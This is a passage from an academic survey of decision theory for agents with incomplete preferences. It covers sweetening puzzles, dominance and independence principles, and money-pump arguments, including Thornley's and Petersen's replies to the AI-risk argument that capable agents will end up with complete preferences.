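If the coin lands heads, she compares A+ with B and has no preference. If it lands tails, she compares B+ with A and again has no preference. So she knows in advance that she won't prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the plain one's. Yet the sweetened gamble averages 8 on both scales, while the plain one averages 7.

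### The case for taking the sweetened gamble

Hare's first argument is that the sweetening gives her a reason to take one gamble, and she has no comparable reason to take the other. His second argument compares her choice with an easier one, in which there is only one box, holding A or B depending on the coin, and she can take it with or without a dollar. Obviously she should take the dollar. Taking it gives her an even chance of A+ or B+, and leaving it gives her an even chance of A or B, just as the two gambles do in the original choice. If only the prizes and their probabilities matter, she has to take the sweetened gamble in both cases.

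Hare builds this idea into a theory called prospectism. We fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences in every coherent way and give each completed ranking its own utilities. A gamble is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of these completions. This is Levi's rule with completions in place of weightings. A+ ranks above A and B+ above B on every completion, so the sweetened gamble always has the higher expected utility. With a weight of 1/3 on the first scale, for example, the sweetened gamble does 1 point worse on heads and 3 points better on tails. With a weight of 2/3, it does 3 points better on heads and 1 point worse on tails. In both cases it is 1 point ahead on average.

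A principle called stochastic dominance gives the same verdict without using utilities. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) introduces it with two gambles on a coin toss. One pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the other pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less on tails, but anyone who likes money should take it, because it offers the same chances of larger sums. In general, one gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it is at least as likely to give something the chooser ranks at least as high as that prize, and for some prize it is more likely to. The principle requires the chooser to prefer the dominant gamble. In the puzzle, the sweetened gamble is dominant. Both gambles have a 50% chance of giving something at least as good as A, but only the sweetened one has any chance of giving something at least as good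 as A+. The same is true of B and B+.

That definition counts too many gambles as dominant when preferences have gaps. Compare an even gamble on (12, 12) and (0, 0) with an even gamble on A and B. The first has a 50% chance of beating A, and the second has a 50% chance of giving A. The same holds for B, so the first gamble counts as dominant, even though half the time it gives the worst possible outcome and its average on each scale is only 6. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, uses a stricter definition. One gamble dominates another only if we can pair up equally likely parts of the two so that the first gamble's prize is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. The gamble on (12, 12) and (0, 0) fails, because (0, 0) has to be paired with A or B. The sweetened gamble passes, because we can pair A+ with A and B+ with B.

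### The case for being free to take either

In *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences*, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defend a principle called Competitiveness, which applies Sen's rule separately to each way the coin could land. An action is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is not worse than the outcome of any alternative. The plain gamble meets this condition on heads and on tails, so she may take it. In the single-box case, leaving the dollar behind is worse whatever the box contains, so it fails the condition. The two choices offer the same chances of the same prizes, but they differ in which prize the alternative would give in each state.

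(The principle assumes that her choice doesn't affect which state occurs. Someone who ignores an air-raid siren because "either I'll die or I won't, and the shelter is uncomfortable" has forgotten that sheltering changes the odds.)

Miriam Schoenfield defends a similar principle. She objects that if rationality required us to choose the sweetened gamble, it would sometimes require choices that we are certain will bring no more value, even though value is what we care about.

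Bales and colleagues also reply to the argument that only the sweetening counts as a reason. In their example, a person loses all her clothes in a fire, and a charity offers her a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. She can't rank the vouchers. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in which of two boxes. The charity adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin lands heads, a suit to both boxes.

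| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | Suit-shop voucher, suit, dollar | Casual voucher, dollar |
| Left-hand box | Casual voucher, suit | Suit-shop voucher |

With the casual voucher and a suit, she can dress for any occasion, so she would much rather have that combination than anything that includes the suit-shop voucher. She should therefore take the left-hand box. But both boxes offer a 50% chance of each voucher and a 50% chance of a suit, and only the right-hand one has a dollar. If we list her reasons item by item, the dollar seems to be a decisive reason to take the right-hand box, which is the wrong choice.

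This is a good objection to counting items, since a suit can be worth more alongside casual clothes than alongside another suit. But it doesn't affect stochastic dominance, because nothing in the right-hand box is an improved version of the casual voucher with the suit. It also doesn't affect an argument by Francis and Gustafsson, which counts the respects in which she cares about the outcomes. On the first scale, the sweetened gamble is 7 points ahead on heads and 5 behind on tails. On the second, it is 5 behind on heads and 7 ahead on tails. It is therefore better on balance in every respect she cares about, and the scores can already reflect any extra value that two goods have together.

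Another objection concerns uneven odds. Suppose a die decides what is in the boxes, so that the sweetened gamble gives A+ with probability 1/6 and B+ with probability 5/6, while the plain gamble gives B with probability 1/6 and A with probability 5/6. Under prospectism she may take either gamble, because a completion that ranks A far enough above B favours the plain one. In the single-box version she should take the dollar at any odds. Bales and colleagues conclude that the single-box case doesn't really support prospectism, which requires her to take the sweetened gamble only when the odds are exactly even.

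They are right about why the single-box case is so clear, but prospectism is only that fragile if it allows completions in which the difference between A and B is enormous compared with the sweetening. If neither scale may be given more than twice the weight of the other, the sweetened gamble is better at every weighting when the probability of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4. Outside that range, the plain gamble offers a much better chance of one of the two items, which seems a good reason to take it.

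### Deferring to a better-informed self

A defender of Competitiveness can point out that if the chooser knew how the coin had landed, she would have no preference between the prizes, whichever way it had landed. The defender can then argue that, since she would have the same tastes and more knowledge, she can surely adopt that attitude now.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that deferring to an informed self doesn't work in general. Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble that gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and one that gives A on heads and A+ on tails. She knows her informed self won't be indifferent, because one gamble will have given A+ and the other A, but she should still be indifferent now. Or suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails, or decline to bet, and both bets have poor odds. Her informed self would prefer the winning bet to declining, but she should decline. Anyone who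 thinks she should defer when her informed self would have no preference, but not in these cases, has to explain the difference.

Schoenfield's idea that only outcomes matter suggests an explanation. Perhaps a state should count for a gamble if the chooser prefers its outcome there, against it if she prefers the alternative's, and for neither if she has no preference. But this supports a requirement, not just a permission, because it implies that she should prefer a gamble if she prefers its outcome in some states and has no preference in the rest. An example with three gambles that depend on three equally likely states shows what goes wrong.

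| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | A+ | B | A |
| G | A | A+ | B |
| H | B | A | A+ |

F gives a better prize than G in state 1, and she cannot rank their prizes in the other two states, so she should prefer F to G. For the same reason, she should prefer G to H because of state 2, and H to F because of state 3. Her preferences then form a cycle, even though all three gambles offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

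Bales and colleagues suggest a stronger version of Competitiveness that would require these choices if she faced the gambles two at a time. They don't rely on it, and the weaker version survives because it only says what she may do. But it's hard to see why gaps should count as neutral in deciding what she may choose but not in deciding what she should prefer.

### Swapping heads and tails

The dispute now depends on whether it matters which prize goes with which side of the coin. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* sets it out using a third gamble, which swaps the plain gamble's prizes to give A on heads and B on tails. If she is indifferent between the plain and swapped gambles, she should prefer the sweetened one to both, because it is better than the swapped one on heads and on tails. So anyone who accepts Competitiveness has to deny either that she should be indifferent to the swap or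 that, when she is indifferent between two gambles, a sure improvement to one should make her prefer it to the other.

Doody thinks this alone won't persuade anyone. People who find swapping harmless think states matter only because they determine the chances of the prizes. People who accept Competitiveness think that what the chooser can know about how the actual outcomes compare also matters. Each side's best reason for its own principle is a reason to reject the other's.

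Rabinowicz takes the first side and argues for Permutation, a principle close to the claim that swapping is harmless. His account of value gives a natural reason to agree with him. If each permissible ranking of A and B has its own utilities, the sweetened gamble ranks higher on all of them. The chooser is therefore required to prefer it, even though she could permissibly prefer B to A+ if the coin lands heads, or A to B+ if it lands tails. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks that a person with a gap in her preferences has no ranking at all.

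Francis and Gustafsson give an argument that doesn't rely on rankings she lacks. It assumes that her preferences are transitive and that they satisfy the sure-thing principle, which lets us ignore any state in which two gambles give the same prize. It also assumes that she should be indifferent to swapping two prizes between equally likely states if the prizes are fully comparable, meaning that one is at least as good as the other in every respect she cares about. For instance, if one side of a fair coin gives A and the other gives a dreadful outcome Z = (0, 0), she shouldn't care which side gives which.

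They then use Z as a stepping stone between A and B. Again there are three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A | B | Z |
| Second gamble | Z | B | A |
| Third gamble | B | Z | A |
| Fourth gamble | B | A | Z |

1. The first two gambles agree in state 2. Elsewhere they only swap A and Z, so she is indifferent between them.
2. The second and third gambles agree in state 3 and swap B and Z elsewhere, so she is indifferent between them too.
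3. The third and fourth gambles agree in state 1 and swap A and Z elsewhere, so she is again indifferent.
4. By transitivity, she is indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth.
5. Those two agree in state 3. Ignoring that state leaves one even gamble that gives A in state 1 and B in state 2, and another with the prizes swapped. She must be indifferent between them, although she can't rank A and B.

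The same reasoning applies to the coin, so she is indifferent between the plain gamble and its swapped version. The sweetened gamble gives a better outcome than the swapped version whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she has to prefer it to the swapped version, and therefore to the plain gamble as well.

The doubts about swapping came from prizes that cannot be ranked, and every swap in steps 1 to 3 involves a comparable pair. That is the reply to a critic who says the assumption about comparable prizes is too close to the conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion but keeps transitivity and the sure-thing principle has to care which side of the coin gives the good prize and which gives the terrible one, either when the good prize is A or when it is B. The critic might also worry that we could now rank A against B by how far each is above Z. Francis and Gustafsson answer that apples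 and oranges can both be preferable to poison without a single scale measuring how much better each is.

The sure-thing principle is the part of the argument most likely to be challenged. It has had critics since the 1950s, when Maurice Allais described cases where many people let a prize that both gambles share affect their choice. Francis and Gustafsson think those people are irrational. Someone who disagrees can keep Competitiveness, but the usual defenses of such choices concern attitudes to risk, not incomparable prizes. The case for choosing the sweetened gamble is therefore stronger.

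### Negative Dominance

Someone who accepts all of this might still hesitate over another gamble. Suppose she can have (7, 7) for certain or a fair coin flip between (12, 3) and (3, 12). The gamble averages 7.5 on both scales, which is better than 7, but she prefers neither of its prizes to (7, 7). Swapping the prizes for heads and tails doesn't help, because she still wouldn't get a prize she prefers to (7, 7), however the coin lands. Stochastic dominance doesn't settle the choice either, because the gamble has no chance of giving her something she ranks at least as high as (7, 7).

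Lederman argues that she has good reason not to prefer the gamble. He proposes a principle called Negative Dominance: if she prefers one gamble to another, she must prefer at least one of the first gamble's prizes to at least one of the second's. (A sure thing counts as a gamble with one prize.) The two prizes need not occur in the same state, so the principle is weaker in this respect than Competitiveness. Under it, she can prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one because she prefers A+ to A, even though the two never occur on the same side of the coin. But she cannot prefer the gamble on (12, 3) and (3, 12) to (7, 7).

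Lederman points out that when preferences are complete, Negative Dominance requires only that one gamble be at least as good as another if every prize of the first is at least as good as every prize of the second. Nobody disputes that. The principle is more controversial when preferences are incomplete, but he gives an intuitive argument for it. Suppose we offer her all three outcomes and she can't rank any pair. We then offer her a choice between (7, 7) and a coin toss between the other two instead. If she has no special fondness for coin tosses, it would be odd for this second choice to be easy. The coin toss averages (7.5, 7.5), but she will receive one of two lopsided prizes, neither of which she prefers to (7, 7).

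People who represent preferences with a set of utilities usually have to disagree. If the set contains one weighted total for each permissible weighting, the gamble is worth 7.5 on every total, while (7, 7) is worth 7. Any representation by a set of utilities satisfies independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom about mixing lotteries.

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them lets someone keep independence in this case, but it doesn't help with every gamble of this kind. Multiplication gives 36 for each prize and 49 for (7, 7), so someone who uses it prefers (7, 7) and satisfies independence. Lederman has an argument that doesn't assume any particular formula. His example is Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. Moving her holdings to (7, 7) turns his gamble into an even chance of A+ = (11, 5) and B+ = (5, 11), which is the sweetened gamble again. Neither prize is preferred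 to (7, 7).

Besides independence, the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that more on one scale and no less on the other is an improvement, which is slightly looser than the strict rule. The second is that she values a gamble at its average prize when the prizes differ on only one scale, which is roughly what it means to value each point equally and be neutral about risk.

1. An even gamble on (3, 7) and (11, 7) is worth (7, 7) to her, and so is an even gamble on (7, 3) and (7, 11). By independence, she is also indifferent between (7, 7) and the roll of a four-sided die with one of these prizes on each side.
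2. We improve two of the prizes, changing (3, 7) to (3, 11) and (7, 3) to (11, 3). She now prefers the roll to (7, 7).
3. Half of the improved roll is an even gamble on (3, 11) and (7, 11), which is worth (5, 11), or B+. The other half is an even gamble on (11, 3) and (11, 7), which is worth (11, 5), or A+. By independence, she is indifferent between the improved roll and an even gamble on A+ and B+.
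4. She therefore prefers an even gamble on A+ and B+ to (7, 7), which Negative Dominance forbids.

The assumption about single scales also conflicts with Competitiveness, even without independence. Suppose one gamble gives (3, 7) on heads and (11, 7) on tails, and another gives (7, 5) on heads and (7, 11) on tails. The first is worth (7, 7) and the second is worth (7, 8), so she should take the second. But she can't rank the two prizes whichever way the coin lands, so under Competitiveness she may take the first. Lederman thinks this is a strong reason to reject Competitiveness and keep only the weaker principle.

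### Which principle to give up

Francis and Gustafsson also reject Negative Dominance. In their example, a job offers a choice between a plain package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a mystery package, which is an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays linearly would presumably prefer the plain package, even if she wouldn't prefer it to either of the gamble's outcomes for certain. But the plain package may seem attractive only because 5 days of holiday sounds awful. It wouldn't sound awful to someone who valued every day equally, and it's hard to have intuitions on behalf of someone with such unusual tastes.

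They have a better case from population ethics. Imagine a theory on which a higher quality of life makes an outcome better, but a large enough difference in population size makes two outcomes incomparable. An even gamble between a much smaller and a much larger population might have the same expected size as the status quo and a guaranteed higher quality of life. It is plausibly better than the status quo even if neither of its outcomes is, and it's clear where the extra value comes from. (Readers who don't accept that the gamble is better because the expected sizes match won't be persuaded.)

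How odd it is to prefer the gamble on (12, 3) and (3, 12) to (7, 7) depends partly on how she chooses when all three outcomes are available. Levi's rule then forbids choosing (7, 7), as it forbade the compromise career, because on any weighting (7, 7) is worth 7 and one of the other two is worth at least 7.5. A follower of Levi can therefore say that she prefers the gamble to an option she would already have rejected. Lederman discusses this reply but finds it implausible that she may choose (7, 7) when only one of the other outcomes is available but not when both are.

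It also depends on why she can't rank the outcomes. If one exact weighting is correct and she doesn't know what it is, at least one of the prizes is better than (7, 7), but she can't tell which. Her preference for the gamble is then no harder to explain than any other bet made in ignorance. Lederman suggests something similar for cases of vagueness. The gamble might be definitely better than (7, 7) even though neither prize definitely is, provided it is definite that at least one of them is better. Neither explanation works for someone who thinks it is false that (12, 3) is better than (7, 7) and false that (3, 12) is.

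For people who hold that view, Lederman works out a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. On this theory, a gamble is worth its average only when she can rank every pair of its prizes. An even gamble on (11, 11) and (5, 5) is worth (8, 8), but an even gamble on A+ and B+ has no single value. He proves that this rule is consistent with both stochastic dominance and Negative Dominance. Under the rule, she has to take the sweetened gamble over the plain one, but she can't rank the sweetened gamble against a sure (7, 7).

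A drawback of theories of this kind is that independence fails in strange cases. They have to reject step 1 or step 3 of the argument, and Lederman thinks rejecting step 3 is more plausible. Someone who rejects step 3 thinks that one half of the die roll is worth exactly B+ and the other half exactly A+, but she isn't indifferent between the roll and an even chance of A+ and B+. She also can't represent her preferences with a set of expected utilities, since preferences represented that way satisfy independence.

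The long tradition of rejecting independence because of Allais's cases doesn't help much here. People in that tradition usually say that a rational person may be averse to risk, and they allow that she may be risk-neutral and satisfy the axiom. On Lederman's theory, someone with Mira's incomplete preferences has to violate it even if she is risk-neutral. He wants explanations of why independence fails there and of why Negative Dominance would fail if we kept independence. He doesn't claim to have either, and he leaves open which principle to reject.

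Independence seems better to keep than Negative Dominance, at least for someone whose preferences have gaps because she hasn't settled on a weighting. She would endorse taking the gamble on (12, 3) and (3, 12) under every weighting she is considering, so she can take it now. But Negative Dominance remains attractive for someone who denies that any weighting represents her values.

### Whether completeness would be simpler

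A supporter of completeness could say that these two puzzles are evidence against incomplete preferences. An agent who could rank every pair of prizes could satisfy independence, stochastic dominance, Competitiveness and Negative Dominance together, so neither puzzle would arise.

Lederman agrees that his puzzle should make us somewhat more confident in completeness, but he doesn't think it is strong evidence. Suppose two outcomes really are incomparable in value, the person choosing between them knows this, and nothing else is at stake. It's hard to see how we could persuade her to prefer one. So the puzzle should make us much more confident that rational preferences are complete only if it makes us much more confident that all outcomes are comparable in value.

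He doubts that it does, because the value of outcomes and the value of gambles may be different things. We can tell whether one bundle of dollar bills is worth at least as much as another by counting the bills. It's much harder to say when one casino bet is worth at least as much as another, and some people think the answer varies with the gambler's attitude to risk. That difficulty gives us no reason to doubt how we count dollar bills. Similarly, we may learn little about whether one career is better than another from trouble with gambles on careers.

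This reply works better for value than for preferences. A person has to choose between gambles, so she needs attitudes to them that she can act on, and a rule that works only when outcomes are certain would be of limited use. But she doesn't need completeness for that. If she represents her preferences with a set of utilities, she can satisfy transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance while leaving A and B unranked. She has to give up Competitiveness, which isn't much of a loss because it has serious problems of its own. In cases like Mira's, she also has to give up Negative Dominance. It is less clear how serious that loss is, and a person who finds Negative Dominance obviously true has some reason to reconsider whether her preferences really have gaps.

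## Choosing in sequence without ending up worse off

An agent that can't rank A+ = (11, 5) against B = (4, 10) can choose either one without making a mistake, but two such choices in a row can leave it worse off. Suppose it holds A+ and a trader offers B in exchange. Sen's rule allows the swap because the agent has a preferential gap between the two. The trader then offers A = (10, 4) in exchange for B, and Sen's rule allows this swap for the same reason. If the agent makes both swaps, it ends up with A, which is one point lower than A+ on both scales.

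This series of choices is a money pump. The agent's preferences allow each choice, but the series leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. The trader can continue by offering (3, 9) for A, then (9, 3) for (3, 9), and so on. After ten swaps the agent has (6, 0).

The trader needs some luck, though. An agent with cyclic preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, has to accept every swap around the cycle and would pay a little each time. Philosophers call this a forcing money pump. The pump for preference gaps is non-forcing, because the agent could refuse either swap without acting against its preferences. If it decides each of the first two offers by a coin toss, it ends up with A a quarter of the time.

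### Refusing every doubtful swap

An agent can avoid the money pump by refusing any swap that would leave it worse off on at least one scale, as Bewley's inertia rule requires. It then keeps A+ when the trader offers B, which is the first swap in the pump.

Now suppose that the agent starts with A, and that the trader will offer B first and then A+ in exchange for B. The agent refuses B, because its first score would drop from 10 to 4. If it had B, it would also refuse A+, because its second score would drop from 10 to 5. The refusal rule, which protected the agent from losing a point on both scales, therefore also stops it from gaining a point on both by swapping twice to reach A+.

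The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth once proposed this rule for agents with incomplete preferences, which he pictured as committees whose members can each veto a trade. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out the missed gain. Both failures happen because the agent considers each swap separately.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses a case like the first one, which Chang had described in 1997, to argue that rational preferences must be complete. The argument needs something like these four premises:

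1. The agent knows from the start which offers are coming, and can work out what it would do at each point.
2. When it has a gap between two options, it may rationally choose either.
3. What it may rationally choose at any point depends only on what it can still get from there, and not on what it passed up earlier.
4. A rational agent that knows all this doesn't make a series of choices that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept.

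Once the agent has B, it can keep B or swap it for A. By the third premise, it doesn't matter that the agent used to have A+, so by the second it may take A. At the first offer, the agent knows that swapping will lead to B or A. If it would toss a coin between those two, swapping is an even gamble that averages 7 on each scale, and the agent can't rank (7, 7) against (11, 5), so it may make the first swap too. Both steps towards A are therefore permissible, which contradicts the fourth premise. Gustafsson concludes that the agent should not have had the gap.

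The first premise is there because losing out through ignorance wouldn't show that anything is wrong with the agent's preferences. For example, someone who sells a house a week before the council announces a new railway station nearby has only been unlucky.

Most critics attack the third premise, but it has some appeal. Suppose two agents both hold B, one because it gave up A+ and the other because it found B in the street. Both can now keep B or take A, and nothing else will ever happen to either of them. It seems odd that one may take A and the other may not. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a related complaint about Gustafsson's case against cyclic preferences, and points out that an agent could look at the whole sequence before starting. The title is a little unfair, because under the third premise the agent can remember A+, but the memory doesn't affect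 what is rational.

### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley replies that an agent with gaps can follow a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. An agent that swaps A+ for B has turned down A+. When the trader then offers A, the agent refuses, because A is worse than A+. It therefore finishes with A+ or B, never with A. Refusing A means keeping B, and since the agent doesn't prefer A to B, it isn't left with an option it likes less.

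Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would make it act against a preference if it excluded Y for being worse than X while the agent preferred Y to Z. But Z would then also be worse than X, by transitivity. An agent that had looked ahead would have seen that turning down X led only to worse options, and would have taken X.

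The rule works only if the agent can foresee its later options. Suppose the agent swaps A+ for B, and then an unexpected fire destroys B, leaving the agent to choose between A and A− = (9, 3). The rule forbids both because they are worse than A+, although the agent should clearly take A. The rule needs an exception for surprises like this.

Whether the rule answers Gustafsson depends on what the money pump is meant to prove. Thornley is mainly arguing against a prediction, common in writing about AI risk, that sufficiently advanced AI agents will have complete preferences because incomplete ones would leave them too badly off. To rebut that prediction, he only needs to show that an agent could keep its incomplete preferences, avoid the losses and never act against a preference. But Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires. He could reply that an agent following Thornley's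 rule avoids the losses only through a lucky habit, because it could rationally have taken A at the second step.

To answer that, we have to reject the third premise and hold that an agent that has given up A+ for B would be irrational to take A. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley discusses a puzzle about a sequence of choices between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari, and argues that agents can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He thinks the relation between preferring an option and being rationally permitted to choose it is subtler than philosophers usually assume. This seems the better view, because the agent that gave up A+ can see that taking A would complete a losing sequence, which isn't true of the agent that found B in the street.

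### Comparing whole sequences

Looking back at rejected options doesn't help the agent that starts with A and refuses B, because it hasn't yet been offered A+ and so hasn't directly turned it down. Thornley therefore adds a forward-looking policy of not settling for an option if the agent will be able to get a better one later.

He derives both policies from what he calls the Caprice rule, after a similar rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability functions. The agent looks at where each available sequence of trades would end. It discards a sequence if another would end at least as high on all of the agent's utility functions and higher on at least one. Then it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. In the second case, the sequences end at A, B and A+. The agent discards the one that ends at A, so it has to accept B and can then stop or go on to A+.

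| Rule | Starts with A+, offers of B then A | Starts with A, offers of B then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse any swap between unranked options | A+, B or A | A, B or A+ |
| Refuse any swap that some scale opposes | A+ | A |
| Never take less than you turned down | A+ or B | A, B or A+ |
| Caprice | A+ or B | B or A+ |

Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers by treating an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose the agent holds A and can swap it for B, and there is a 50% chance that the trader will then offer A+. If the agent would accept A+, swapping amounts to an even gamble between A+ and B, which averages (7.5, 7.5). The agent can't rank that gamble against A, which is worth (10, 4), so it may keep A.

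One commenter thought the agent should have to swap. If the second offer comes, swapping brings A+ instead of A, and if it doesn't, swapping brings B, which isn't worse than A. Thornley replied that an agent that always reasoned like this would have cyclic preferences. Let A− be (9, 3) again and B− be (3, 9). The agent would have to prefer B to an even gamble on B− and A+, prefer that gamble to A, prefer A to an even gamble on A− and B+, and prefer that gamble to B. The stronger version of Competitiveness, which also counted gaps as neutral, has the same fault.

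### Petersen's theorems

Thornley's arguments cover fairly simple sequences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves more general results. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. He calls it opportunistic if its preferences and choice rule never even allow it to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. The first money pump and the missed swap to A+ are failures of opportunism.

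For most of his results, Petersen assumes only Suzumura consistency, a condition weaker than transitivity. It requires that no cycle of weak preferences contain a strict preference. An agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, with a gap between X and Z, violates transitivity but satisfies Suzumura consistency.

He starts from a choice rule that Richard Bradley calls Strong Maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first eliminates every option that it disprefers to another. It then eliminates any option that it regards as exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this until it can eliminate no more. If preferences are transitive, the second step changes nothing and the rule is the same as Sen's.

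Petersen applies Bradley's test to plans. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is acceptable at a given point if it passes the test among the plans still available and no plan that passed at an earlier point is better than it. In the first money pump, after an agent has swapped A+ for B, both B and A pass the test among what remains. But A+ was available earlier and is better than A, so only B is acceptable. In the second case, A fails the test at the start because A+ can still be reached. The rule gives the same results as Caprice in both cases.

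Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should plan, so Petersen considers several approaches. A myopic agent looks only at the next choice. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now and reconsiders at every step. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them.

| Agent | Without chance | With chance |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, using Bradley's rule | Unexploitable, but not always opportunistic | No result |
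| Naive, using Petersen's rule | Ends only with options that passed the test at the start | Consistent over time, if probabilities don't depend on later plans |
| Sophisticated, using Petersen's rule | Same | Consistent over time, even if they do |

Consistency over time means that a plan is acceptable at one point if and only if its continuation is acceptable at the next. So the agent never has to abandon an acceptable plan, and never ends up following one that it would have rejected at the start. Probabilities could depend on later plans if, say, a good predictor has filled a box based on its prediction of what the agent will do after looking inside.

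Both results about chance require that the agent's preferences don't change and that, under each of its utility functions, it values a plan with several possible continuations at the probability-weighted average of those continuations' values. Petersen also assumes precise probabilities and a finite number of plans. He proves that working backwards with Bradley's rule alone isn't enough for opportunism, even with a standard fix for ties and gaps, so the condition about the past is important. He leaves out the proofs for the resolute agent, which adopts a plan and sticks to it whatever happens, because an agent that never departs from an acceptable plan can't fall into this kind of trap.

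These theorems show that an agent that rejects Gustafsson's third premise can keep its preference gaps without a sure loss, in long and complicated sequences as well as in the two-step examples. They don't refute the premise. Petersen's rule violates it, since what the rule allows in a choice between B and A depends on whether the agent once had A+. Petersen's later *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* presents the conflict as one between Aumann's doubts about completeness and the common view that rational choices are consistent over time. It characterises the most permissive rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

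### Would the agent choose to complete its preferences?

Wentworth had argued that a system with gaps could avoid losses by behaving like the committee with vetoes. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, persuaded him that this was wrong. Wentworth and David Lorell then wrote that such agents have an incentive to complete their preferences. In their example, two people share a pizza. One vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and the other vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom. If each gives up a veto in advance, they can both expect to do better.

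We can use the four options to build a version with numbers. Suppose a coin is flipped. On heads, the agent starts with A and the trader offers B, and on tails, the agent starts with B and the trader offers A+. The agent has four possible plans.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | A | B | (7, 7) |
| Accept B, refuse A+ | B | B | (4, 10) |
| Refuse B, accept A+ | A | A+ | (10.5, 4.5) |
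| Accept both swaps | B | A+ | (7.5, 7.5) |

An agent that refuses every doubtful swap follows the first plan. If it commits to accepting both swaps, it still gets B half the time, but it gets A+ instead of A the other half, which is better on both scales.

If the two situations aren't equally likely, the agent can randomise. Suppose tails comes up three times in four. An agent that refuses every offer gets A a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time. It can instead commit to accepting B whenever it is offered, and A+ one time in three when that is offered. It then still gets B three quarters of the time, but gets A+ instead of A the rest of the time.

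Wentworth and Lorell argue that this trick works whenever preferences have the sweetening pattern, in which the agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank either against B. They show that without this pattern, a finite set of options fits on a single scale. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, and that agents will make commitments or modify themselves until they maximise a utility function. They offer this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and note some complications, such as committee members who expect different offers.

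Petersen answers that they have assumed a bad way of choosing. An agent that compares whole plans rejects "refuse both swaps" before it starts, because "accept both swaps" is better on both scales, so making a commitment would add nothing. The agent can't rank the other three plans, so it may follow any of them, and nothing in the example requires it to adopt one particular ranking of A, A+ and B.

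(This does depend on judging gambles by their averages. "Accept both" against "refuse both" is another version of Hare's puzzle, since the agent can't rank the two results on heads or on tails. Under Competitiveness it could still refuse both swaps, which is a further reason to reject Competitiveness.)

Thornley gives a different reply, about who would make the commitment. An agent that looks ahead can use the Caprice rule, so it has no losses to prevent. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't notice that it missed A+, so it has no reason to change. The pressure to change has to come from something else that looks ahead on the agent's behalf, such as a designer. Wentworth and Lorell do mention that designers, evolution and the training of AI systems could play this part.

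A designer can't always reduce the number of missed gains by completing the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B, and two cases are equally likely. In the first, B would lead to A+, so the agent misses out if it picks A. In the second, A would lead to B+, so it misses out if it picks B. If it picks A with probability p, its chance of missing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first case has a probability of 0.6 instead, a designer can reduce that chance to 0.4 by making the agent always pick B.

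Thornley admits, though, that even if nothing pushes an agent to close its preferential gaps, its preferences may not give it a reason to keep them open. An agent that prefers X to Y normally has a reason to resist coming to prefer Y to X, because it would then make choices that it now thinks are worse. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference between them.

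### Whether memory amounts to a ranking

If an agent's rule for choosing depends on its past choices, we might suspect that its preferences aren't really incomplete. After giving up A+ for B, it will reliably keep B when the trader offers A, which looks like a preference for B over A. Researchers use the term trammelling for the worry that, as the agent makes more choices, its past might restrict it until it acts just as an agent with complete preferences would.

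But if an agent with the same preferences gives up B+ for A, it will then reliably refuse the trader's offer of B. No single ranking of A and B explains both refusals. The agent refuses because it preferred A+ to A and B+ to B all along.

A long series of offers can also distinguish the agent from one with complete preferences. Petersen's rule and Thornley's both allow the agent to swap A+ for B+ and back indefinitely, because neither option is worse than the other. An agent with complete preferences could do this only if A+ and B+ were tied, which the small-improvement test would rule out.

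Wentworth's response to Petersen is more troubling. In the example with the coin, each of the three acceptable plans fits some complete ranking. An agent that ranked B above A+ would accept B and refuse A+, one that ranked A above B would refuse B and accept A+, and one that ranked B between A and A+ would accept both swaps. The rejected plan fits no ranking. So the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had a complete ranking. On Wentworth's account, Petersen has only moved the completion to the beginning.

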